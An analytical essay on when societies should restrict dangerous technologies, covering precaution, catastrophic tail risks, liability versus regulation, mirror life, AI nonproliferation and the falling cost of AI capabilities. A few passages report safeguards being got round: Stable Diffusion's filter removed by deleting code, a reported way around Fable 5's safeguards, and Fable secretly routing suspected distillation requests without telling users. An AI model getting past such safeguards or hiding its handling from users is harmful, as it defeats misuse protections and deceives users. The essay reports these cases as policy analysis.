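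The strong version of the precautionary principle requires people who create a potential risk to prove that it is acceptable, and requires governments to regulate even if no one can show that harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects this version, arguing that it "leads in no directions at all" because regulation creates risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and doing nothing.

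Sunstein is more sympathetic to precaution against catastrophes. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he compares precaution to insurance and thinks it can be sensible to spend a lot to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, such as a terrorist attack. In the 2024 paper, he discusses a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, whose modest forms rest on a limited extra aversion to catastrophe. In the break-even example, someone who counted each death in a catastrophe as twice as bad as an ordinary death would accept the $3 billion restriction if it removed about 0.02 points of annual risk, instead of 0.04.

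Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable in the hardest cases, where the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more is imprudent. If that means taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". This is a rather casual ending for a paper that repeatedly warns about the downsides of excessive precaution.

### Probabilities with no track record

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein considers 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as possible probabilities that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years, and sees no good basis for choosing among them. John Maynard Keynes observed that people in this position tend to assume the future will resemble the past, but the fact that earlier inventions did not destroy civilisation gives little reassurance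 that AI will be safe.

Still, governments have to decide, since leaving a technology alone is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to support them either. Rough and disputed probabilities, based on expert judgement, are normal in risk management. Sunstein largely agrees. He thinks complete uncertainty is rare and officials can often put a probability within some range. Righetti even estimated a range for the number of people who would try to start an epidemic.

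Another worry is that multiplying probabilities by losses leaves people open to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet by threatening a harm so vast that even a minuscule chance of it outweighs the money. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this does not apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. The same reply works for biological misuse. Righetti's figure of 0.15% a year is nearly half the chance that engineers gave for the New Orleans flood, and people accept flood defences as a reasonable response to a risk of that size.

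### Losses dominated by rare extremes

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, a 0.1% chance of one that kills a million, and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 100 million. The expected deaths are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a year. The largest attack accounts for 90% of the total, although it has only about a 1% chance of happening in a century. A safeguard that stopped every attack of the two smaller kinds would prevent 99% of attacks but only 10% of the expected deaths.

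The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman went further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), arguing that in some cases the expected loss has no limit. People have seen few extreme events, so they cannot be sure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Allowing for this uncertainty gives the distribution a "fat tail", which means that the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls off slowly. The answer may then depend on where the analyst cuts off the tail, whereas leaving out the most extreme outcomes of a thin-tailed distribution still gives roughly the right answer.

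Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied with simpler mathematics. Let c be consumption, or what people have to live on. Suppose that near zero the probability density of c is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail, and that the loss of wellbeing is proportional to 1/c^(α − 1), where α measures how strongly people dislike risk. The expected loss is then proportional to the product, c^(k + 1 − α), added up over all values of c down to zero. This total is finite only if α is less than k + 2. With k = 1, for example, it is finite if α is 2.5 but infinite if α is 3.5. A fat tail therefore makes the expected loss infinite only if wellbeing also falls without limit, and fast enough, as consumption approaches zero.

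Nordhaus finds the consequences of Weitzman's assumption absurd. It would require people to pay for a $10 trillion project that could deflect an asteroid that would otherwise reduce consumption to zero, however small the chance of a collision. He also points out that Weitzman's theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, the risk of them would not justify spending more on asteroid defence.

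Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinite losses. Weitzman (2011) himself wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the theorem's particular form. A death toll also can't exceed the number of people alive, so it can't be infinite. But Nordhaus accepts a milder version of Weitzman's argument, in which the total is finite and rare extremes still make up much of it, as in the example of the three attacks. His point about policy applies to this version too. A restriction should count as preventing the attack that kills 100 million people only if it would stop the people able to carry it out, and they may be the ones best able to get round it.

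### Errors in the analysis itself

An estimate of risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the report's argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe applies only if its argument is sound. Suppose the estimate is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possible flaw adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, so the overall chance is about a thousand times higher than the reported one.

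Safety analyses do sometimes contain flawed reasoning. Before physicists switched on a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, a safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that it would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed that part of the argument was faulty because it relied on the Earth's survival so far, even though no one would be around to observe a world in which the Earth had not survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but no one could have known that beforehand.

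Correcting for the chance that an estimate is wrong matters most when the estimate is tiny. Righetti's 0.15% is large enough that the correction could raise or lower it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his model is badly wrong. If the true risk would then be 1%, the overall estimate roughly doubles, to 0.32%. If it would be 0.01%, the estimate falls only to about 0.12%. The correction has a much bigger effect on claims that terrorists could never make a pandemic virus, or that a safeguard would fail only once in a million attempts. Ord and colleagues recommend having independent teams reach the same answer by different methods, and asking one group to argue that the danger is real while another tries to assess it objectively.

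### Restriction has its own risks

The only cost of restriction considered so far is money. But a restriction could also cause a catastrophe, for instance by delaying a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. It could leave a society too poor to protect itself, or give a government powers that it later uses to kill its own citizens. In the break-even example, the $3 billion restriction had a net benefit of $4 billion a year. If it also added 0.06 percentage points to the annual chance of some other disaster costing $7 trillion, it would do more harm than good.

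Precaution alone cannot determine which policy to choose, because both restricting a technology and leaving it unrestricted can lead to catastrophe. This symmetry objection also applies to maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad. If the worst case with a restriction is a natural pandemic without a vaccine, and the worst case without the restriction is an engineered pandemic, one still has to judge which is worse. If they are equally bad, the rule gives no answer.

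But the objection does not make the two sides equal. Ord and colleagues consider whether their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. Misuse and restriction could both cause harm in plausible ways, so one has to estimate their risks separately instead of assuming that they cancel out.

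A government can repeal a restriction, but no one can recall a released open-weight model or bring back the dead. Governments don't always repeal restrictions that have stopped being useful, however. Sunstein notes that waiting can be valuable because people may learn more in the meantime, although delay also has disadvantages. This supports delaying a dangerous technology, but opponents of regulation can use the same argument to delay regulation.

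### Hanson's and Tabarrok's criticisms

The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of the symmetry objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post named after Bostrom's idea. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the downsides of stronger government because, he said, people already knew them. Hanson thinks that anyone looking for new reasons to want more government should look equally hard for new reasons to fear it. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and doubts that anyone can reliably weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more government against those that would justify less.

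He also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had not seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computers, though many people claim this. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, and who looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and did not find one. Heavy weapons kill more people but need large support teams, and per dollar a nuclear weapon is about as lethal as an assault rifle. A reader correctly replied that thieves do not pay for the weapons they steal, but as far as anyone knows no terrorist has ever had a nuclear weapon.

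The best reply to Hanson is that a trend may give no warning. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. A chart of the power of explosives up to 1944 would not have predicted this. Building those bombs required the resources of a state, but Bostrom thinks this was luck. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that easy mass destruction is already close, but it is much weaker evidence about what a future invention might make possible.

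The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues, more optimistically, that inventions can protect against one another, as a cheap vaccine protects against an engineered virus. If every dangerous invention has such an antidote, the antidote is more likely to arrive before the threat or alongside it when more people are inventing more things at once. If the antidote arrives later, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. Broad restrictions could increase the danger by delaying antidotes along with threats and, as Kurzweil also argued, by stopping mainly the responsible people.

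Much depends on whether the antidotes exist. Tabarrok infers that they do, largely from the enormous number of beneficial inventions, but that number is no evidence that any of them stops a particular weapon. Bostrom suspects that there may never be a protective technology against nuclear weapons. Faster research also helps less than it seems to, because it does not speed up all the work of defence. Suppose a defence takes six years to invent and four to manufacture and distribute, and the chance of an attack is 1% a year. Doubling the speed of research cuts the wait from ten years to seven, but the chance of an attack before the defence is ready falls only from 9.6% to 6.8%.

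Tabarrok's argument about government is stronger. Some of the deadliest events in history were states killing or starving their own people, and a world government with the power to watch everyone could do the same on a larger scale, with no rival state to stop it. It would also have reasons to build dangerous weapons to stay in power, and to suppress inventions that might threaten its rule. Bostrom can reply that he never claimed such a government would be desirable overall, only that protection against catastrophe counts in its favour. But that reply doesn't settle whether it would reduce the total risk, which is what Tabarrok disputes.

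Tabarrok and Bostrom are closer on smaller measures. Tabarrok thinks moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good, and Bostrom supports targeted controls, although he expects them to cover only some of the dangers. The fear of tyranny is a strong argument against a single world authority but a very weak one against requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers.

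## Why restrict the technology, and what does restriction cost?

Most law applies only after someone gets hurt. For example, a driver who knocks over a cyclist pays damages afterwards. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has studied when the law should intervene before harm occurs. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), he classifies legal intervention by its timing. The law can prevent a dangerous act, punish the act whether or not it causes harm, or impose a penalty only after harm occurs.

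Intervening only after harm occurs is cheap, because most dangerous behaviour hurts nobody. Shavell guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they dealt with every careless act instead of only those that caused an injury. In a later model, Shavell (2012) showed that this gives rules triggered by harm an inherent cost advantage over regulation. An injury also provides evidence of how dangerous something is, such as leaving a certain wire exposed, which a regulator may not otherwise know.

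The threat of a penalty works badly, however, when the offender can't pay it or doesn't expect to be caught. Shavell imagines an act that gains someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. If he has to pay only when a loss occurs, the penalty will deter him only if he has at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing less than that costs him less than 50 on average. If he also has an even chance of escaping detection, he must have at least 1,000 to be deterred. A fine of 100 for the act itself, if it were sure to be imposed, would deter anyone who has at least 50. Shavell gives similar reasons for punishing attempted crimes and for requiring hotels to install sprinklers.

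The same arithmetic applies to a company that sells a dangerous technology. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and its product has a 0.1% annual chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. At $7 million per death, the attack would cause a loss of $7 trillion, so the expected loss is $7 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: inability to pay, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, administrative cost, and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the danger.

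Someone willing to die in an attack is harder to deter than someone with no money, because no penalty is large enough. Bostrom points out that deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. Punishment also only reduces the number of offences, which is enough only if society can survive those that still happen. Deterring 99 of every 100 car thieves would be a great success, but if 100 people could each start a pandemic that killed a billion, deterring 99 of them would still leave one who could kill a billion people.

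These are reasons to act before harm, but they don't favour restricting technology over finding attackers. Shavell's examples of prevention include a fence around a reservoir and the use of force to stop a gunman. A police officer has to find the right person in time, while a fence keeps out even a polluter whom nobody suspects, along with people who only want to swim. Shavell thinks that if the state can't tell which gun owners will threaten someone, it may do better to punish those who brandish their guns than to stop everyone from carrying one. That advice assumes the authorities have time to act between the first visible sign and the harm.

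### Halving the number of attackers

Another argument for restriction is that reducing the number of people who want mass destruction may help only a little. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of undeterrable actors would reduce the risk from a technology that makes mass destruction easy by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

His reason is that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. He treats the required number as roughly uniform on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Suppose N people are willing and able to attack, all of them succeed, and the largest number that might be required is M, which is more than N. The chance that N attackers are enough is then log N / log M. Halving N removes this share of the risk:

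log 2 / log N

That is 30% if N is 10, 10% if N is 1,000, and 5% if N is a million. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than about 8,000 people worldwide, cannot be deterred. If N is 8,000, the formula gives 8%, in the middle of his range.

The result is sensitive to M, though. Bostrom illustrates his assumption with a technology that is about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Reaching his threshold for devastation, 1.2 billion deaths, would take 1,200, 120, 12, two or one attackers, respectively. If 8,000 people were ready to attack, halving their number would not prevent devastation in any of the five cases, because 4,000 attackers are enough for each. If 2,000 were ready, halving their number would prevent it in one of the five cases, because the remaining 1,000 would be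 fewer than the 1,200 needed.

A more important assumption is that the attackers succeed. Suppose that one success is enough for a catastrophe, that attackers act independently, and that most of them fail. The effect of halving their number then depends on how many successes one would expect over the period:

| Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance with half as many attackers | Reduction in risk |
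|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 49% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 8% |

Righetti's estimate for today, a 0.15% annual chance of a deadly epidemic, implies about 0.05 expected successes in thirty years. His threshold is much lower than Bostrom's, but at that rate halving the number of people who try would remove almost half the risk. Bostrom's small percentages apply to a world where, by his definition of this kind of vulnerability, the technology is already so easy to use that devastation is extremely likely. Work on people's motives, or on catching malicious people, is therefore valuable now but would become less so as attacks became easier.

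The argument also counts against partial restrictions on the technology. N is the number of people who are both willing and able, so halving the number who are able has the same small effect as halving the number who are willing. To reduce the risk by three quarters in Bostrom's model, a restriction would have to cut the 8,000 potential attackers to about nine. Never developing the technology would achieve this, but a licensing scheme that half of them could evade would not.

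### What to give up

Stopping all technological development would meet it too, but Bostrom rejects this. He thinks this is unrealistic, because people almost everywhere would have to stop inventing, and he considers the permanent stagnation that would result an existential catastrophe in itself. He does support giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. Laser enrichment could let a country produce bomb material with less energy and in a smaller plant, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

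Societies can change when a technology arrives instead of abandoning it or leaving it alone. Bostrom uses the term differential technological development for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds an early example in the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who spread knowledge of how to defend cities to make aggressive war impractical. He distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous one safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant, from defences against it and substitutes that make it unnecessary.

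This can help even if every possible invention eventually gets made. Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and the chance of an attack in between is 1% a year. The chance of an attack before the defence is ready is then 4.9%. Delaying the weapon by two years and developing the defence two years sooner would cut it to 1%. Tabarrok's proposal to speed up everything would also shorten the gap, but it would bring the weapon sooner.

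Even a month can matter if a scientist's work changes when a dangerous invention arrives. If the invention creates a 1% annual chance of an attack that kills a million people, a month's delay saves about 830 lives on average, provided the defence still arrives on time. Scientists often say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if a scientist's work made no difference to when an invention arrived, it would be a waste of money.

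Changing the order of inventions requires knowing which ones are dangerous. Bostrom admits that the idea makes no sense in his original urn metaphor, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Sandberg adds that people are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most. The strategy also doesn't solve the problem of a weapon against which no good defence is possible.

### Mirror life

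Biologists are now trying to give up work on mirror life before anyone has created it. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror organism, most likely a bacterium at first, would have all of this reversed. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might fail to detect it.

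In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called in the journal *Science* for an end to efforts to create mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report explaining why. Several of them had previously considered mirror organisms a long-term scientific goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. A mirror bacterium could use fewer nutrients, but they argued that a sufficiently robust one might still thrive if someone released it, by accident or on purpose. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, says in HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* that absolute biological containment does not exist.

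Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror life was still hypothetical as of July 2026. Glass said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed it was a bad idea. But Ireland finds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect, partly because scientists have to decide which work to allow. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body has trouble breaking them down. The Straits Times proposes continuing to allow useful molecules, limiting work aimed at whole organisms, and adding global rules and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions in June 2026, according to Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*.

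Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* credits the 2024 appeal with halting progress in the field and contrasts this with AI. The comparison is a bit unfair to AI developers, because mirror organisms have no customers, nobody was close to making one, and most of the medical benefit comes from molecules that don't require a living mirror cell. The appeal is a good example of a restriction that sacrifices little, but it is weak evidence that scientists would give up something profitable.

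### Keeping AI from rogue actors

AI is already profitable, and most proposals to restrict it aim to control who can use its most dangerous abilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base theirs on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They think rival great powers can deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. Terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, so for these "rogue actors" they would limit capabilities instead of trying to influence intentions. Their nonproliferation policy has three pillars:

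- **Compute security** means knowing where advanced AI chips are and preventing smuggling. The model is the control of enriched uranium and of the ingredients of chemical weapons. Sellers would need licences that record each chip's recipient, and chips could check their own location and shut down in the wrong country.
- **Information security** means protecting the parameters of the most capable models from theft, including theft by employees, as governments protect weapons secrets.
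- **AI security** includes safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests. The parallel is with DNA suppliers that screen orders for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on controlling chips because chips are physical objects and because the computing power used to make a model predicts its performance, with a correlation above 95%. The comparison with uranium is imperfect, though, because every bomb needs its own uranium, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy it for almost nothing. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models but offers much less protection once a dangerous model's parameters have spread.

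Safeguards also depend on keeping the parameters secure. Anderljung and Hazell recall that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The three pillars are therefore less independent than they appear, since one theft of the parameters can defeat two of them.

### When a restriction does more good than harm

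Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions for restricting capabilities: later measures are inadequate, the harm is severe, and the restriction causes little disruption to legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition because there is no good defence against them and threatening to retaliate risks escalation.

Harm can be large relative to a technology's benefits, or large in the worst case. An app that removes the clothes from photographs of real people probably does more harm than good overall, so making it useless is no loss. Drug discovery software does far more good than harm, but its worst misuse is severe enough to justify spending heavily on a well-aimed safeguard. To meet the third condition, a developer might log what a model produces and for whom, which barely affects honest users but helps the police later.

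They combine these considerations in what they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is the product of two ratios:

value ratio = (misuses / uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (average effect on misuses caught / average effect on uses caught)

If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefits lost. Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition inverts the targetedness ratio in one place, but the formula is correct.

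Suppose people make 10 million legitimate biology requests to an AI model each year, worth $10 each, and would-be attackers make ten requests, each of which adds $50 million of expected harm. The uses are worth $100 million and the misuses cost $500 million, so the value ratio is 5. If every blocked request loses its whole effect, three possible restrictions compare as follows:

| Restriction | Misuses stopped | Uses blocked | Harm prevented | Value lost | Product |
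|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise filter | 80% | 2% | $400 million | $2 million | 200 |
| Crude filter | 10% | 20% | $50 million | $20 million | 2.5 |
| Complete ban | 100% | 100% | $500 million | $100 million | 5 |

The crude filter blocks a fifth of legitimate requests and only a tenth of malicious ones, but it is still worthwhile because the misuses are so harmful. People often object that restrictions hinder honest users more than attackers, who have reasons to look for a way round them. That objection is decisive only when the harm is smaller. If each malicious request added $5 million of expected harm instead of $50 million, the crude filter and the ban would both do more damage than they prevented, while the precise filter would still be well worth having.

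However, the product is a poor guide to choosing among restrictions that pass the test. The precise filter scores forty times higher than the ban, yet the ban has a slightly larger net benefit ($400 million against $398 million) because it stops the last two misuses. When misuse is catastrophic, the misuses a restriction fails to stop matter more than how efficiently it stops the rest. The ban's advantage assumes that attackers have no other source. Whether a restriction can hold once many actors can build the technology is a separate question.

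It is also easy to leave some losses out of such a sum. Anderljung and Hazell warn that society will be worse at finding out what the most capable models can do if academics lose access to them. Precise rules may also need to be kept secret. Anderljung and Hazell compare misuse filters to speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are.

### Burdens and power

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into the problem with secrecy in 2026. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that in April the company gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected companies that run critical infrastructure. On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, which passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model and notified users when it did. It also did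 this in cases of suspected distillation, which means training another model on its answers, but without notifying users. Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic had apologised and made that safeguard visible too.

On 12 June, after Amazon told White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, the government imposed export controls on both models. The controls covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the models entirely because the rule was too complex to comply with. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Nearly all the people who lost access had done nothing wrong.

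The Stimson Center analysis gives more attention to who gains power. Gated releases let a few companies decide who may use the strongest models and what answers other people get. Export controls give officials leverage over the companies. The recent controls followed a public dispute over military use of Claude, which made some people suspect a political motive. That suspicion is unproven, but officials who can withdraw a product for safety reasons can also threaten to do so for other reasons. Other countries also learned that Washington could cut them off at will, which may push them towards Chinese models. Even so, the analysis concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

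Secrecy increases this power, because the public can't judge a rule whose reasons it isn't allowed to know. In Bostrom's story of an atomic bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery, the government would have to close university physics departments without being able to say why. Excluded physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Others might publish the secret on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish information about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge by the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny.

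### "Extraordinary" interventions

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think such costs call for a higher standard of justification. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that is expected but not yet demonstrated. It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools others might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example by emergency declaration.

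The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the case for it must be, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists, such as making society more resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips modest and voluntary testing of models before release milder still. They object mainly to the measures they think nonproliferation would lead to. Nuclear nonproliferation required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although uranium provided a physical bottleneck. They argue that AI has nothing equivalent, so governments serious about keeping dangerous abilities scarce would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps control the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

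Defenders of restriction can fairly reply that much ordinary safety law has the first two marks. A restaurant must pass an inspection before it serves anyone. Shavell's examples also include tollgates that keep hazardous cargo out of tunnels, and Anderljung and Hazell mention commercial drones with built-in limits on where they can fly. Few people consider these rules extraordinary, although most of the people they bind would never have hurt anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that officials know a lot about fires and food poisoning from experience. Shavell says that regulators mostly limit themselves to behaviour they can confidently call undesirable, and a hotel required to install sprinklers can still operate.

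That answer is weaker for catastrophes. Requiring demonstrated harm before restricting a technology makes sense when the first harm would be a kitchen fire, but not when it would be a pandemic. Evidence can also come before any attack, for example from tests of what a model or a novice can do. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, so they disagree with people who favour restriction about how much evidence is enough and how well the alternatives work.

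The third mark concerns how governments make a rule, and they can often avoid it. A legislature could pass the same restriction after public debate and set it to expire unless renewed. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe a case in which the ordinary process narrowed a rule. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime, which made it a measure against people who intend harm and hardly a restriction on information.

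Legislatures are slow, however, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that the American government is bad at normal policymaking. There is time to legislate against a danger that is a decade away, as the scientists thought mirror life was in 2024, and a ban on mirror life would burden very few people. But if a company wants to release a new AI model next month, an emergency order may be the only restriction that can take effect in time, and it would affect millions of users.

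## Can a restriction hold once many actors can build the technology?

A government can restrict only the people it can reach. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that did almost as well as Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in tests of hacking ability. Some people conclude from such cases that restriction is futile. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June by the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Business, takes this position. It interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people.

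In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The ability to build a dangerous technology spreads from a few actors to many.
2. Once many actors have it, at least one will publish or misuse it.
3. Nobody can withdraw a technology after someone has published it.
4. No government or agreement can control every actor who might publish it.
5. Restriction will therefore fail, and is not worth attempting.

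### Easy nukes

All four premises hold in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, in which an atomic bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In the thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the easy method and tries to stop it from spreading.

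Szilard would first try secrecy. He could ask other physicists to stop publishing, but they would have little reason to listen unless he explained the danger, and explaining it would spread the secret. Meanwhile, physics would advance until any inventive science student could work out the method.

If President Roosevelt had banned nuclear research outside secure government laboratories, careless or disgruntled employees would eventually have leaked the secret, and spies would have carried it abroad. Even without leaks, scientists in other countries would have made the discovery independently, and an American ban would not have applied to them.

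The government could then try to seize the materials. After a few cities were destroyed, voters might accept a ban on glass, but broken glass would still be scattered across the landscape. People would hide batteries before the police could collect them, and no modern society can do without metal. To enforce the ban, the state would need informants, home raids, constant monitoring and perhaps on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns when the survivors' descendants relearn how to make glass and electricity.

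The story shows that some technologies would be impossible to restrict for long. It gives little evidence of how common they are, because Bostrom removed every obstacle that makes restriction work in practice. His imaginary bomb is simple to discover and needs no scarce material or large organisation. A frontier AI model currently needs a huge data centre and a team of specialists, so it matters how quickly those requirements shrink.

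### Falling costs

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target is whatever systems are most capable at a given time. A fixed-capability target is a specific ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, whichever system provides it. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, so few actors can reach it and a regulator can watch them. But once someone has achieved a given ability, the cost of reproducing it falls. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability problem because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack.

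Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how this happens. Money buys computation, and computation produces performance:

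performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is how much computation a dollar buys, and f_a is how well training methods turn computation into performance. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar bought from AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better training methods halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these improvements cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

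Actual prices fell at similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of about 3.8-fold a year. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a drop of 3.2-fold a year. These rates are several years old and mostly concern image recognition, so today's could be quite different.

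Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, which is roughly what GPT-4 reportedly cost. The cost of reproducing it would fall as follows:

| Years after first appearance | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 3.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $6.9 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $480,000 |
| 6 | $137,000 | $33,000 |
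| 8 | $15,000 | $2,300 |

At the slower rate, the cost drops below $100,000 after a little more than six years. Righetti estimated that about 220 million people could afford laboratory equipment costing $10,000 to $100,000, so by then the cost alone would stop few serious attackers, though they would still need skill and data. Leading companies publish much less about their methods than they used to, so an outsider's costs may fall more slowly than the companies' own.

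Pilz and colleagues call this fall in the price of a given ability the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. When costs have fallen a hundredfold, $1 million buys a model that used to cost $100 million, and $100 million buys one that would have cost $10 billion. Companies that spend heavily therefore stay ahead and will usually encounter a dangerous ability first. Their lead gives governments some warning, and their stronger models may help with defence, but neither stops the older ability from spreading.

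The leading developers' advantage can also shrink. If performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for recognising handwritten digits, the leaders have little left to gain and everyone else catches up. Some dangerous tools may also need little computation to build. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3. Rules that cover only very large data centres would not apply to a dangerous biological model of that size.

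The first premise therefore holds over a period of years. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about two years to catch up if it relied only on costs falling threefold a year, but abilities are currently spreading much faster than that.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. Developers of closed models keep the models' parameters private.

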